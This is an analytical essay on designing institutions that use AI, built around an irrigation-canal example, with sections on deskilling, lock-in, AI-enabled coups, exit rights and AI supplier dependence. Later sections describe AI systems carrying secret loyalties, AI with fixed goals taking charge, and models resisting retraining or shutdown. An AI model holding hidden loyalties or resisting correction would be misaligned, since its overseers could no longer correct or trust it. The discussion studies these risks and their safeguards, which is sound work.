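Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed at that level after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teacher, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest another explanation. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that nothing worse than paying 10 shekels was likely to happen, and they still knew that after it ended.

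The second explanation matters for any AI that imposes small automatic penalties. Fear of expulsion deters theft on the canal. If the AI charges a few dollars for every extra draw and nobody ever expels anyone, the farmers may conclude that expulsion will never happen. The neighbours' watch would then be useless as a backup, even if it still caught a quarter of thefts.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres, this time recording each family's lateness. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine.

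Other evidence points the other way. In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. According to Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences might explain why the fine worked. But the town had no comparison group, and the figures cover only the time when the fine was in force. In online surveys by other researchers, people said they would comply more under similar imaginary fines, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. These answers are weaker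 evidence than the actual behaviour of the Haifa parents.

Fishing, forestry and irrigation are closer than day care to the institutions an AI might design. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) reports an experiment in which groups of eight Colombian villagers played a game for money. Each player chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood, which damaged everyone's water. The group would earn most if each player spent one month, while purely selfish players would each spend six. Without any rule, the villagers averaged a little over four.

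The researchers then gave five groups a limit of one month, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a fine for every month over the limit. Collecting immediately dropped below two months, then climbed back to 4.1, no different from before the rule. Nine other groups got no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds. They cut their collecting from 4.4 months to 3.5 and kept it there. By the end they were earning about 26% more than the regulated groups.

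Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out concern for the group. Before the rule, players spent about 3.5 fewer months collecting than would have earned them the most, and by the end the gap was only 1.7 months. But the fine lowers the amount of collecting that earns the most, so a player who ignored the fine and collected as much as before would also seem to have become more selfish. The researchers never lifted the rule, so the experiment can't show whether the damage would have lasted.

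The largest study here in which support did end, *Temporary PES do not crowd out and may crowd in* (Moros, Vélez and colleagues, 2022), found no damage. In it, 676 Colombian farmers played a game about conserving forest. Those who received temporary payments for conserving went on conserving at least as much after the payments stopped as before they began, while conservation fell over time among farmers who were never paid. The paper also lists eleven earlier studies in which payments ended. Nine found no crowding out, and one, in Mexico, did. In the eleventh, in Ecuador, landowners kept conserving while payments were interrupted where the risk of deforestation was low, but not where it was high.

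Payments reward people, whereas monitoring and fines suggest distrust, so these results are less reassuring about an AI that polices a rule than about one that pays people to follow it. The game also covered only the short run. The Ecuadorian result suggests checking whether people have become less willing to follow the rule in the situations where they gain most by breaking it, which on the canal means in a dry August.

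Whether people chose the penalties themselves also seems to matter. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes laboratory groups that shared a resource and could pay to fine one another. Groups that could fine but not talk earned 39% of the possible maximum, and the cost of the fines wiped out what they had gained. In another experiment, six groups could hold a "constitutional convention" to set their own limits and fines. The four that reached an agreement earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreement only 4% of the time. The other two earned 56%. Six groups is a very small sample, and the four that agreed may have been more cooperative from the start.

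Outsiders can weaken cooperation when they replace rules that already work. Farmers in Tanrwan, a village in the Indian state of Bihar, used to repair their channels twice a year and patrol the canal upstream for illegal diversions. In 1978 a government agency set up a formal association there, with bylaws that closely followed a 42-clause model. The agency made the farmers line their channels with bricks and adopt a rotation that didn't suit their land, and its officials then failed to release water on schedule. It later accused the association's leader of embezzling materials, although nobody had set up a way to keep records. Tang and Ostrom's *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* reports that the farmers ended up cooperating less than before the agency arrived. Incompetence clearly did much of the harm, so a reliable AI might do less. But an AI can draft model bylaws even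 more easily than an agency can, and it may not know about local practices such as the patrols.

### When people lose a skill, or never learn it

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published by Budzyń and colleagues in August 2025, covers four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, experienced doctors there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for examinations they did without AI. The study compared different patients at different times, so a heavier workload or a healthier group of patients could explain part of the fall.

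In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in an exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. They did 127% better than the book-only group in practice and about as well in the exam.

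An institution's old members can lose a skill through lack of practice, as the doctors seem to have done. Members who join after the AI has taken over may never properly learn it, like the pupils. In both studies, the weakness didn't show while people were using the AI, so a committee can't judge its members' skills from how smoothly the canal runs with the AI's help.

There is much less evidence about people who govern. Ryan Calo's worry that legislators will never learn to write laws is an informed opinion not backed by data. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, added in the same NPR report that legislators who rely on AI too much may stop thinking problems through and "abdicate" to it. That would be harder to reverse than a loss of drafting skill, because a legislature can hire a drafter within weeks but can't hire someone to decide what its members want.

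Individual skill also matters more for some jobs than for others. The farmers need only one person who can work out quotas by hand, but they need seven farms to keep watch. Suppose each trained person or farm is unavailable one week in five, independently of the others. With one trained clerk, nobody can calculate quotas in 20% of weeks. With two, this falls to 4%, and with three, to under 1%. But even if all ten farms know how to keep watch, fewer than seven will be available about one week in eight.

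### What to measure each year

The farmers will get no warning from the theft records, so they have to measure the backup itself. They should take each measurement once before the AI starts work, so that they have a baseline for later years.

| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do each job by hand | Have them do it without the AI, and count those who succeed | Only one person left for any job, or a fall two years running |
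| Time to restore service without the AI | Switch the AI off and time how long the first correct quota, ruling or night's watch takes | Longer than the crops can wait |
| Share of decisions reviewed by someone who could have made them | Count only reviews by people who passed the hand test and may overrule the AI | A falling share, or reviewers who miss planted mistakes |

People tend to overestimate skills they haven't used lately, so the count should come from a test rather than a questionnaire. The test can be short. For example, a would-be clerk could get last year's snow and rain figures and an afternoon to work out the quotas.

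The review figure is the easiest to fake, because a committee chair who just clicks "approve" on forty rulings is counted as having reviewed all of them. A better check is to have the reviewer decide a sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer. Someone can also plant a few wrong rulings to see how many the reviewer catches, and correct the rest before they reach anyone. If the reviewer always agrees with the AI, the AI may be very good, but a reviewer who also approves the planted mistakes is no longer checking the rulings.

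The farmers can use these figures to estimate how much losing the AI would harm them this year. If they could have restarted the watch in two nights when the sensors arrived but would now need a whole season, the institution has come to depend on the AI, even if its written rules haven't changed.

A farmer may know how to keep watch but no longer see why she should, and none of the three measures captures this loss of willingness. The farmers can track willingness by recording how many people turn up for unpaid work and how many disputes neighbours settle before anyone asks the AI.

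### Keeping people able and willing, and what it costs

*Rotating the manual work.* The farmers could switch the sensors off and keep watch themselves one week in five. A full season of watching costs each farm 0.5, so this costs each farm 0.1, and the most that the ten farms should pay for the sensors falls from 5 a season to 4. Suppose this is enough practice for the farmers to take over at once if the sensors fail, and that without it they would lose a season restarting the watch. The rotation is then worth its cost, with the payoffs used earlier, if the chance of losing the AI is above about 3% a season. If losing the AI would otherwise end the agreement for good, a chance of 0.3% is enough.

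The rotation also keeps the upstream farms dependent on the downstream ones, which a training course would not do. Its weakness is that every farmer can see the burden now and hardly any can see the benefit. After three years without trouble, somebody will propose dropping it, and the supplier is unlikely to remind the farmers to keep it, so the rules should require it.

*Drills.* Switching everything off for a few days each year tests how the jobs fit together, which practising them separately can't. The retired clerk, for example, may discover that both her jobs fall on the same morning. Some water will be stolen or wasted during a drill, so the first should take place in a wet month. Later drills should move into the dry season to test whether the backup works when people want to steal. Drills mostly test skill, because farmers who know that the AI will be back on Friday may behave better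 than they would if it had gone for good.

*Letting people answer first.* The Turkish pupils kept up with their classmates when the chatbot gave hints. A committee could likewise write down its own ruling before the AI comments, or have the AI point to the relevant rule and leave the decision to the committee. This takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. If there are forty small disputes a year, it may be enough to do this for ten of them, chosen at random so that nobody can leave the hard cases to the AI.

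The AI can leave penalties to the members. It reports an extra draw, and a meeting of farmers decides what to do about it, under a scale of penalties that they set and can extend from fines to expulsion. Asnières and the laboratory conventions both suggest that people respond better to penalties they helped decide. Meetings are slow, and a committee may be lenient with its friends. But the farmers will have punished somebody at least once before they have to do it without the AI's help, and a would-be thief will have seen them do it.

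## Checking that the rules can still be changed

Even if the canal's farmers have kept up their skills and their quota would hold with or without the AI, it may still be a bad quota. Perhaps three farms have switched from maize to vines since the AI drafted it, and now need half as much water. Every farm still obeys the outdated quota, because the others would expel it for taking more than its share.

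A bad rule can last even if nobody defends it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and Britain needed an act of Parliament in 1846 to settle its "gauge war". A railway can't drop the common gauge alone, just as a driver can't switch sides of the road alone. Railways in the American South kept a wider gauge until 1886, when they agreed on a date and moved thousands of miles of rail in about two days. They could do this because they could all meet and nobody had the power to stop them.

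Lock-in is a state in which rules persist even though the people living under them would change them if they could. Norway's constitution is old but not locked in, since Norwegians have amended it hundreds of times. Age alone doesn't show whether a rule is locked in, because a rule that nobody wants to change can last as long as one that nobody can change. A case where members changed a rule while someone powerful objected is better evidence that the rules can still be changed.

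*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses the term more broadly, calling a feature of the world locked in once the range of ways it could turn out has narrowed sharply, whether or not anyone minds. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, explains that "a state that society cannot escape" is a poor definition because it leaves out rulers who could change the rules at any time but never will. The test for a draft is whether the people under its rules could change them, so such rulers are a warning sign.

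### How machines could keep rules in force

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They claim only that someone could build such an institution, not that anyone will.

A written statement of the founders' values doesn't cover questions they never thought of. A designer could instead store an AI that has learned in detail what the founders wanted and can judge new cases. Keeping several copies protects it from damage. If a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in each copy, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million.

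*Interpreting them faithfully.* The AI also has to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter its goals. For a hard case, the institution could restart the original version, give several copies the facts in different orders, and compare their verdicts. Versions that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than asking the Supreme Court. If a question kept causing disagreement, a cautious institution could ban all enquiry into it.

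Many governments have fallen because soldiers joined a coup or stood aside. If AI systems that shared the institution's goals did every essential job, nobody in those jobs would defect. These systems could also watch everybody else. Using 2022 prices, Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting about as much computing power as a human brain has costs $10 an hour. They expect the price to fall so far that having one AI watch each person would use only a small part of the economy.

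To survive threats from outside, the institution would have to start with military and economic dominance that nobody could contest, which might happen if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then keep copies of everything it needs in many places, so that only a global disaster could destroy it. By one estimate, the risk that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or end civilisation for good is 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate an institution would last a million years on average, and machines that don't depend on crops or sunlight should last longer. Within a billion years or two, it would have to leave the Earth.

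### Where the argument is weakest

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could store its values and survive threats. They are less sure that anyone can build AI that reliably shares the institution's goals, or that those goals would stay fixed as the AI learned. They know of no decisive objection, but say they can't rule out every source of drift. If nobody works out how to build AI that reliably shares an institution's goals, they expect AI systems with goals of their own to end up in charge, so ordinary human politics would not return.

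The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single power could become dominant enough to cause lock-in. He makes this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that also warns of lock-in. Hanson thinks only one scenario comes close, in which a single AI improves so fast that it leaves every rival behind. He is sceptical of such scenarios, and adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Forethought holds that one country could lock in its own constitution without ruling the world, and that two countries could have their machines enforce a treaty between them. This only partly answers Hanson, because the country would still have to keep its share of world power indefinitely.

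History is another reason to doubt permanence, since every regime so far has changed or fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past turmoil doesn't rule out permanence, but it doesn't show that societies will ever settle. Removing one cause of change may also do little to prolong a regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people didn't age.

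Someone assessing a canal scheme or a national constitution doesn't have to settle any of this, because even thirty years under an unwanted rule would be bad enough, and enforcing a rule for that long would take much weaker technology. An institution run by machines can also be open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing one that resists every pressure except a few approved ones, such as a democratic vote. A vote only changes the rules if somebody carries out the result, so the assessor has to check who would.

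### Why rulers have needed many people

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that all state enforcement, like the enforcement of a court's judgment, depends on people choosing to act. The same dependence limits rulers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and warn that advanced AI could do all these jobs while obeying one person. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI, which could then pass it on to the AI systems it helps to design. A plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not step in.

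To see how this changes a ruler's calculation, suppose a president has lost an election and wants to stay in office. Staying is worth 10 to the president, and a failed attempt is worth −20. The attempt needs ten officials and fails if any of them refuses. Each has a 90% chance of cooperating, independently of the others.

| Officials the president has replaced with obedient machines | Chance that nobody refuses | President's expected gain from trying |
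|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | −9.5 |
| 3 | 48% | −5.7 |
| 6 | 66% | −0.3 |
| 7 | 73% | +1.9 |
| 10 | 100% | +10 |

Even after replacing six officials with machines, the president does better to leave office. After the seventh replacement, trying to stay becomes the better choice, although the three remaining people are as likely to refuse as before. Real officials watch one another, as in Weingast's game, so the change could come after fewer or more replacements. An assessor who only asks whether each new machine is safe will miss this change.

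The power to refuse also affects how a ruler governs from day to day. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that this need may matter even more than elections do. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 1 and raises the pupil's later output by 5. With a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 1.5, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue pays for the school. If AI reduces that gain in output to 2, the state gets back only 0.6, and the same ruler closes the school.

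This can happen without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while politicians increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. They compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its taxpayers. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

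Jedlička objects that this account treats citizens as passive. He argues that all of its feedback loops make the danger worse. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform decline across the world is unlikely.

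He is probably right that people will resist. But the screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a time when employers and states no longer need people. The machine-breakers, whose employers needed them less, had little lasting success. If both sides are partly right, people should secure a working power to change the rules before others stop needing their cooperation.

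### An AI that refuses to help

AI developers could try to restore the check by training their models to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

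Suppose that copies of one model do the jobs of all seven officials in the example, and that there is a 50% chance the model would refuse to help. The president's chance of success falls from 73% to 36%, and an attempt is no longer worthwhile. But unlike the officials, who each decide separately, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so anyone who can retrain the model can remove all seven refusals at once.

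Anthropic keeps the power to retrain Claude. The company wants Claude to be free to refuse an order but not to resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle disagreements about safety, and staff who bypass them are not entitled to Claude's cooperation. This arrangement protects people better against a rogue employee than against the company acting officially. Anthropic writes that it has internal safeguards against official misuse and hopes to strengthen them. It also acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect.

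An article in Lawfare objects to calling Anthropic's document a constitution, because a constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and this document does not set out to do that. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude's instructed refusals to conscientious objection, which people normally reserve for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. If Claude has no such commitments, its refusal is a setting that the developer chose and could change.

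An AI that nobody can retrain would be dangerous in another way. One reader of the LessWrong summary of the report by Davidson and colleagues commented that there is no going back if an AI's fixed values turn out to be terrible. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly.

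A draft can reduce both dangers by requiring that several people who don't answer to each other approve any retraining. They should come from rival groups because, as another reader on LessWrong pointed out, leaders who fear an AI-enabled coup may put their own allies in charge of the AI. Even with good overseers, an institution fails the removal test if its only protection against a coup is that its AI would refuse to help, since a president could switch to a more obedient model.

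### Counting the votes needed to end the scheme

The assessor can begin the practical checks with arithmetic. Suppose the firm that operates the canal's AI wants to keep its contract, and can win over individual farms with discounts. The number it needs depends on how the ten farms can end the scheme:

| How the scheme ends | Farms the operator must win over to keep it |
|---|---|
| All ten vote to repeal it | 1 |
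| Seven vote to repeal it (two-thirds) | 4 |
| Six vote to repeal it (a simple majority) | 5 |
| It expires unless six vote to renew it | 6 |
| It expires unless seven vote to renew it | 7 |

A high threshold for repeal may protect minorities, but here it also protects the operator. If the rules have an expiry date, the operator has to find enough supporters to renew them and can't rely on its opponents failing to organise.

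### Expiry dates, and what Madison had against them

In a 1789 letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. He had calculated from life expectancy tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within that period. Enforcing a law for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force and not of right". Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and bribery can stop a majority from getting its way.

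Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that came up for revision so often would lose the respect people give to old institutions. As each expiry date approached, people would fight over property and stop relying on the existing laws.

The canal example supports Madison's argument. When the neighbours keep watch, a thief gains 6 from a theft and loses 7.9 on average. If the whole agreement expires every five seasons, expulsion is a weaker threat in the last season before a vote, because the agreement may end anyway. Farmers then do better by staying honest only if they think renewal is at least 89% likely. With Jefferson's term of 19 seasons, the figure is 79%. If the AI's sensors keep watch instead, the figure for a five-season term is only 36%. Expiry dates are therefore riskiest for an institution that must enforce itself with penalties only slightly larger than the gains from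 cheating.

The farmers can avoid most of the problem by setting an expiry date for the AI's job and not for the quota. If they don't renew the sensors, the quota and the threat of expulsion remain and the neighbours take over the monitoring, so a thief gains nothing by waiting for the vote.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, especially where nobody yet knows the right answer. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Members started under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought these into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This single success doesn't show how often members can end a temporary arrangement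 they dislike. On the canal, members might renew the AI every time out of habit, so the rules should require a few weeks without it before each vote.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to stop others from locking in something worse. The assessor should therefore ask what an unamendable clause protects. A ban on abolishing elections keeps later changes possible, while a clause making a particular AI the final judge of every dispute prevents them.

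A clause can also be unamendable for a limited time. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and barred any amendment to that rule. The rule protected a terrible practice, but it expired, and Congress banned these imports from the first day it could.

People have always been able to stop enforcing an unamendable clause as a last resort. Judges can read it narrowly, officials can ignore it, or a convention can write a new constitution, as the Americans did in 1787 when the Articles of Confederation required unanimity for amendments. Machines that enforce a clause exactly as written would remove this option, so if a draft contains an unamendable clause, people rather than machines should enforce it.

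### Who can change the AI's instructions

If only the operator can update the software, the farmers might vote in June for a larger quota and find that the gates still close at the old limit. The written amendment rule would then have very little effect. Before a scheme is adopted, the assessor should find out who can edit the AI's instructions, who can see the edits, and whether anyone can make an edit alone.

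Rehearsing a rule change is a more reliable check than reading the contract. The farmers could pass a small amendment that the operator dislikes, such as one giving the committee the raw meter readings, and time how long the AI takes to follow it. Every year they should also compare a sample of its decisions with the published rules, because a hacker could alter its instructions, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a secret loyalty may be very hard to detect. These comparisons will catch an AI that already favours somebody, but not one that is waiting for a particular moment to do so.

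They can also rehearse a repeal. Suppose six farms vote to end the scheme and the operator objects. Somebody has to call the meeting, count the votes, switch off the AI and open the gates by hand. If the operator controls any of these steps, the majority can't repeal the scheme without the operator's consent.

### Rules that change slowly

Rules should be hard enough to amend that they still bind the people they are supposed to restrain, but not so hard that mistakes become permanent. For example, if six of ten farms can rewrite a quota whenever they like, it won't protect the other four.

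A delay helps with both problems. Suppose a drought comes at random in one year out of five and tempts six farms to vote themselves the other four's water. If a change needs two votes a year apart, the chance that both fall in drought years is only 4%. A majority that wants the change year after year can still get it. Norway similarly requires an election between proposing a constitutional amendment and approving it. The drawback is that a harmful rule also stays in force for an extra year.

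Changing a rule doesn't have to make people less willing to enforce it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay builds on Hadfield and Weingast's theory, in which people punish whatever a shared institution declares to be wrong. On this view, the rules can change as long as everybody still recognises the same body as entitled to change them. For example, a legislature can start to require seat belts, and people adjust over time. On the canal, the farmers' meeting should be the body that changes the rules. If the farmers have come to treat the AI's announcements as the rules, losing the AI would also leave them without an accepted way to make new ones.

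The evidence doesn't show which threshold is best. National constitutions that are easier to amend seem to last longer, but researchers dispute how much the formal rules matter, and nobody has data on constitutions that machines enforce. The draft can still treat the AI's powers differently from the other rules. A simple majority should be able to withdraw them at once, as long as the neighbours' watch then starts automatically, so that six farms can't switch off the sensors to steal. Extending the AI's powers should take more votes and a delay, because farmers who make them permanent by mistake may not get another vote. If they withdraw the powers by mistake, they lose a season of good monitoring and can vote again.

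## Checking that members can leave, and that the institution can leave its AI supplier

An assessor should check separately whether members can leave the institution and whether the institution can leave its AI supplier, because the two exits affect enforcement differently. A farmer who loses every vote on the quota may still be able to drill a well and leave the agreement. Members who can leave easily have less to fear from expulsion, which can weaken the rules. The farms together may also want to leave the company that runs their sensors, and being able to replace it easily doesn't weaken the rules in this way.

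### Leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The two can work together, since a committee may listen more carefully to a farmer who could leave.

But when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained can leave instead. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and those who remained were more willing to tolerate bad service. Losing customers did little to force the railways to improve, because public money covered their losses.

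The same thing can happen in a vote. Suppose six of the ten farms, a majority, want to replace a lazy clerk. If the two angriest farms have wells and leave, the other four are only half of the remaining eight, and the clerk stays.

When some people leave, it sometimes prompts those who stay to speak up. Thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary in 1989, which showed those at home how many others were unhappy, and large protests followed. Hirschman returned to his theory in 1993 to explain how exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany.

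Research on companies mostly supports the idea that people complain more when they have fewer alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that customers tweeted to major American airlines more when flights ran late, especially where one airline had a large share of the flights. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) found considerable support for Hirschman in complaints about local telephone service, although its theory allowed competition to raise or lower the number of complaints. Neither study covers institutions whose members can vote. For a draft, the assessor can list the members who would find it easiest to leave and check whether they are the ones who speak at meetings and turn up for the night watch.

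### Why clubs keep their promises

Leeson (2011) argues in *Government, clubs, and constitutions* that private clubs keep to their constitutions because their members can go elsewhere, and that governments have much weaker reasons to keep to theirs. His examples of clubs include the mining camps and wagon trains of the nineteenth-century American West, which wrote their own constitutions before the US government arrived.

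He gives three reasons. A club has owners who keep its profits, so they lose money if they break the rules and members leave. Other clubs compete for those members. People choose clubs that suit them, so a club's members tend to agree about what counts as a breach and can threaten to leave together. A government earns more when its citizens produce more, but that doesn't always give it a reason to keep its promises. For example, it can't tax the extra leisure citizens enjoy when they have agreed to work less.

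States can copy some of this. In a federation, people can move from a badly run province to a better one. Elections let voters remove a government without moving. Citizens can more easily agree on when a state has overstepped if it has only a few tasks. Leeson thinks all three help only a little, because a government strong enough to break the constitution can also break the clauses that provide for them. He thinks federalism helps most, because existing provinces may resist losing their powers.

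This objection is too broad. Citizens who expect one another to resist can enforce a clause against a government even if nobody can move away, as in Weingast's theory. Leeson's own later study of Magna Carta, written with Suarez, found that the 1225 version met the conditions for enforcing itself. In making the objection, Leeson also assumes that clubs would compete for members rather than fight over them or stop them from leaving, and he offers the western clubs as examples rather than as a test. His argument is most convincing where members can leave easily and no club has an army.

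The canal is closer to a state than to a club, because a farmer can't move her fields to another canal. She can sell them, but she will get less for land on a badly run canal. The company that runs the sensors is much more like one of Leeson's club owners. It keeps the profits and would lose them if the farms left, so the farms have more influence over the company if they can replace it.

### What a good well does to the penalty for stealing

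In the earlier calculation, an expelled farm got nothing from then on. Suppose it instead gets *x* a season from a well. This is its outside option, meaning what a member gets per period after leaving or being expelled. Expulsion now costs the farm only *b* − *x* a season, so the farm obeys if

*g* ≤ *p* · *d* · (*b* − *x*) / (1 − *d*).

With the same numbers as before (*g* = 6 and *d* = 0.9), the system has to catch at least this share of thefts:

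| Farm's income from its well (*x*) | Share the sensors must catch (*b* = 4) | Share the watch must catch (*b* = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 67% | More than 100% |

The sensors catch 90% of thefts, so they deter a farm until its well brings in about 3.26 a season. The neighbours' watch catches 25% and stops deterring a farm once its well brings in more than about 0.83. A canal where every farm's well brings in an amount between those two figures could look stable for years and fail as soon as the sensors were removed. A government grant for drilling wells would put a canal that had been passing the removal test in the same position.

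When farms leave, fewer also remain to keep watch, and the watch needs at least seven. If four leave, the watch fails even if none of the other six has a well.

One remedy is a deposit that each farm loses if the others catch it stealing. For a farm with *x* = 2, a theft brings in 6, while the watch imposes an expected loss of only about 3.4. A deposit of 10.5 makes up the difference, because the farm has a 25% chance of losing it. A forfeited deposit should go to somebody other than the farms that decide the case, or they will profit from convicting.

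But the threat of expulsion doesn't deter a farm that already plans to leave. To deter it with the deposit alone, the deposit would have to be 24, or six seasons of benefits, which many farms couldn't afford. A notice period helps somewhat. If a farm has to announce its departure a season ahead, its neighbours can watch its gate more closely, and if they have a 60% chance of catching a theft, a deposit of 10 is enough. The farm could still steal before giving notice. Farms that leave honestly should get the whole deposit back, because otherwise it would trap them.

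### Article 50 and Brexit

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since December 2009, lets any member state leave. The state gives notice, and the two sides have two years to agree on terms. If they don't, the EU treaties stop applying to the leaver anyway, unless it and all the other members agree to extend the deadline. The others can't keep a member in by refusing to negotiate, but they can stall until the deadline, and a sudden break usually hurts the leaver more than the rest of the bloc.

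The United Kingdom voted to leave the EU in June 2016 and gave notice on 29 March 2017. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could cancel its notice without the other members' consent, as long as it had not yet left. The British parliament rejected the withdrawal agreement three times, and the EU extended the deadline three times. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020, and most EU rules applied to it until the end of that year. The British government had estimated the financial settlement at £35 billion to £39 billion. It also had to rebuild its ability to negotiate trade deals, because the EU and its predecessor had negotiated them for more than forty years.

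The exit rule itself worked. The two sides quarrelled bitterly, but both followed the procedure, and no other member has left since. The US Constitution had no procedure for leaving when the southern states seceded, so the North and South could not agree on whether secession was lawful, and they fought a war. The two cases differed in other ways too, but it is easier to agree on how members may leave before any of them wants to.

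The EU can suspend a member's vote but cannot expel the member, so it has to enforce its rules without the canal's main penalty. It can also tolerate members leaving more easily than the farmers can.

### Ethereum's split

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of who owns a digital currency called ether. In the spring of 2016, investors put in ether worth about $150 million. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any description of it in words.

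That June, someone took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, by exploiting a mistake in the fund's exit rule. The rule was meant to let members who disagreed with the majority split off and take their share. But the program paid out the share before recording the payment, so the thief was able to collect the same share repeatedly.

The code kept the stolen ether locked up for several weeks, which gave people time to react. Developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% favoured this, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted the new version. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the record and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split owned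 the same amount on both networks afterwards.

The code enforced the fund's rules only as long as people chose to run it. Here they used that power to return stolen money, but they could have used it to rob an unpopular member. An assessor who reads that a draft's rules "execute automatically" should find out who runs the computers and what would make those people stop. The EU's Data Act, as published on the EU's law portal, EUR-Lex, requires a way to stop or interrupt such programs when they carry out data-sharing agreements. The European Commission has proposed deleting this requirement.

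The objectors could leave so easily because a digital record can be copied. Two groups of farmers who fall out can't each keep the whole canal, because water can't be copied. Even on Ethereum, the copy was worth far less than the version that most people used. Leaving is often worth more to a member if others leave too, so the assessor should check whether a group may leave together and divide what it built.

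### When the Pentagon dropped its AI supplier

The US government's 2026 ban on Claude gives some idea of how long it takes to replace an AI. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but its maker, Anthropic, insisted on contract terms against the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Futurism's *Killer Claude* reports that President Trump ordered agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology but also announced a six-month phase-out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to Air Force Times.

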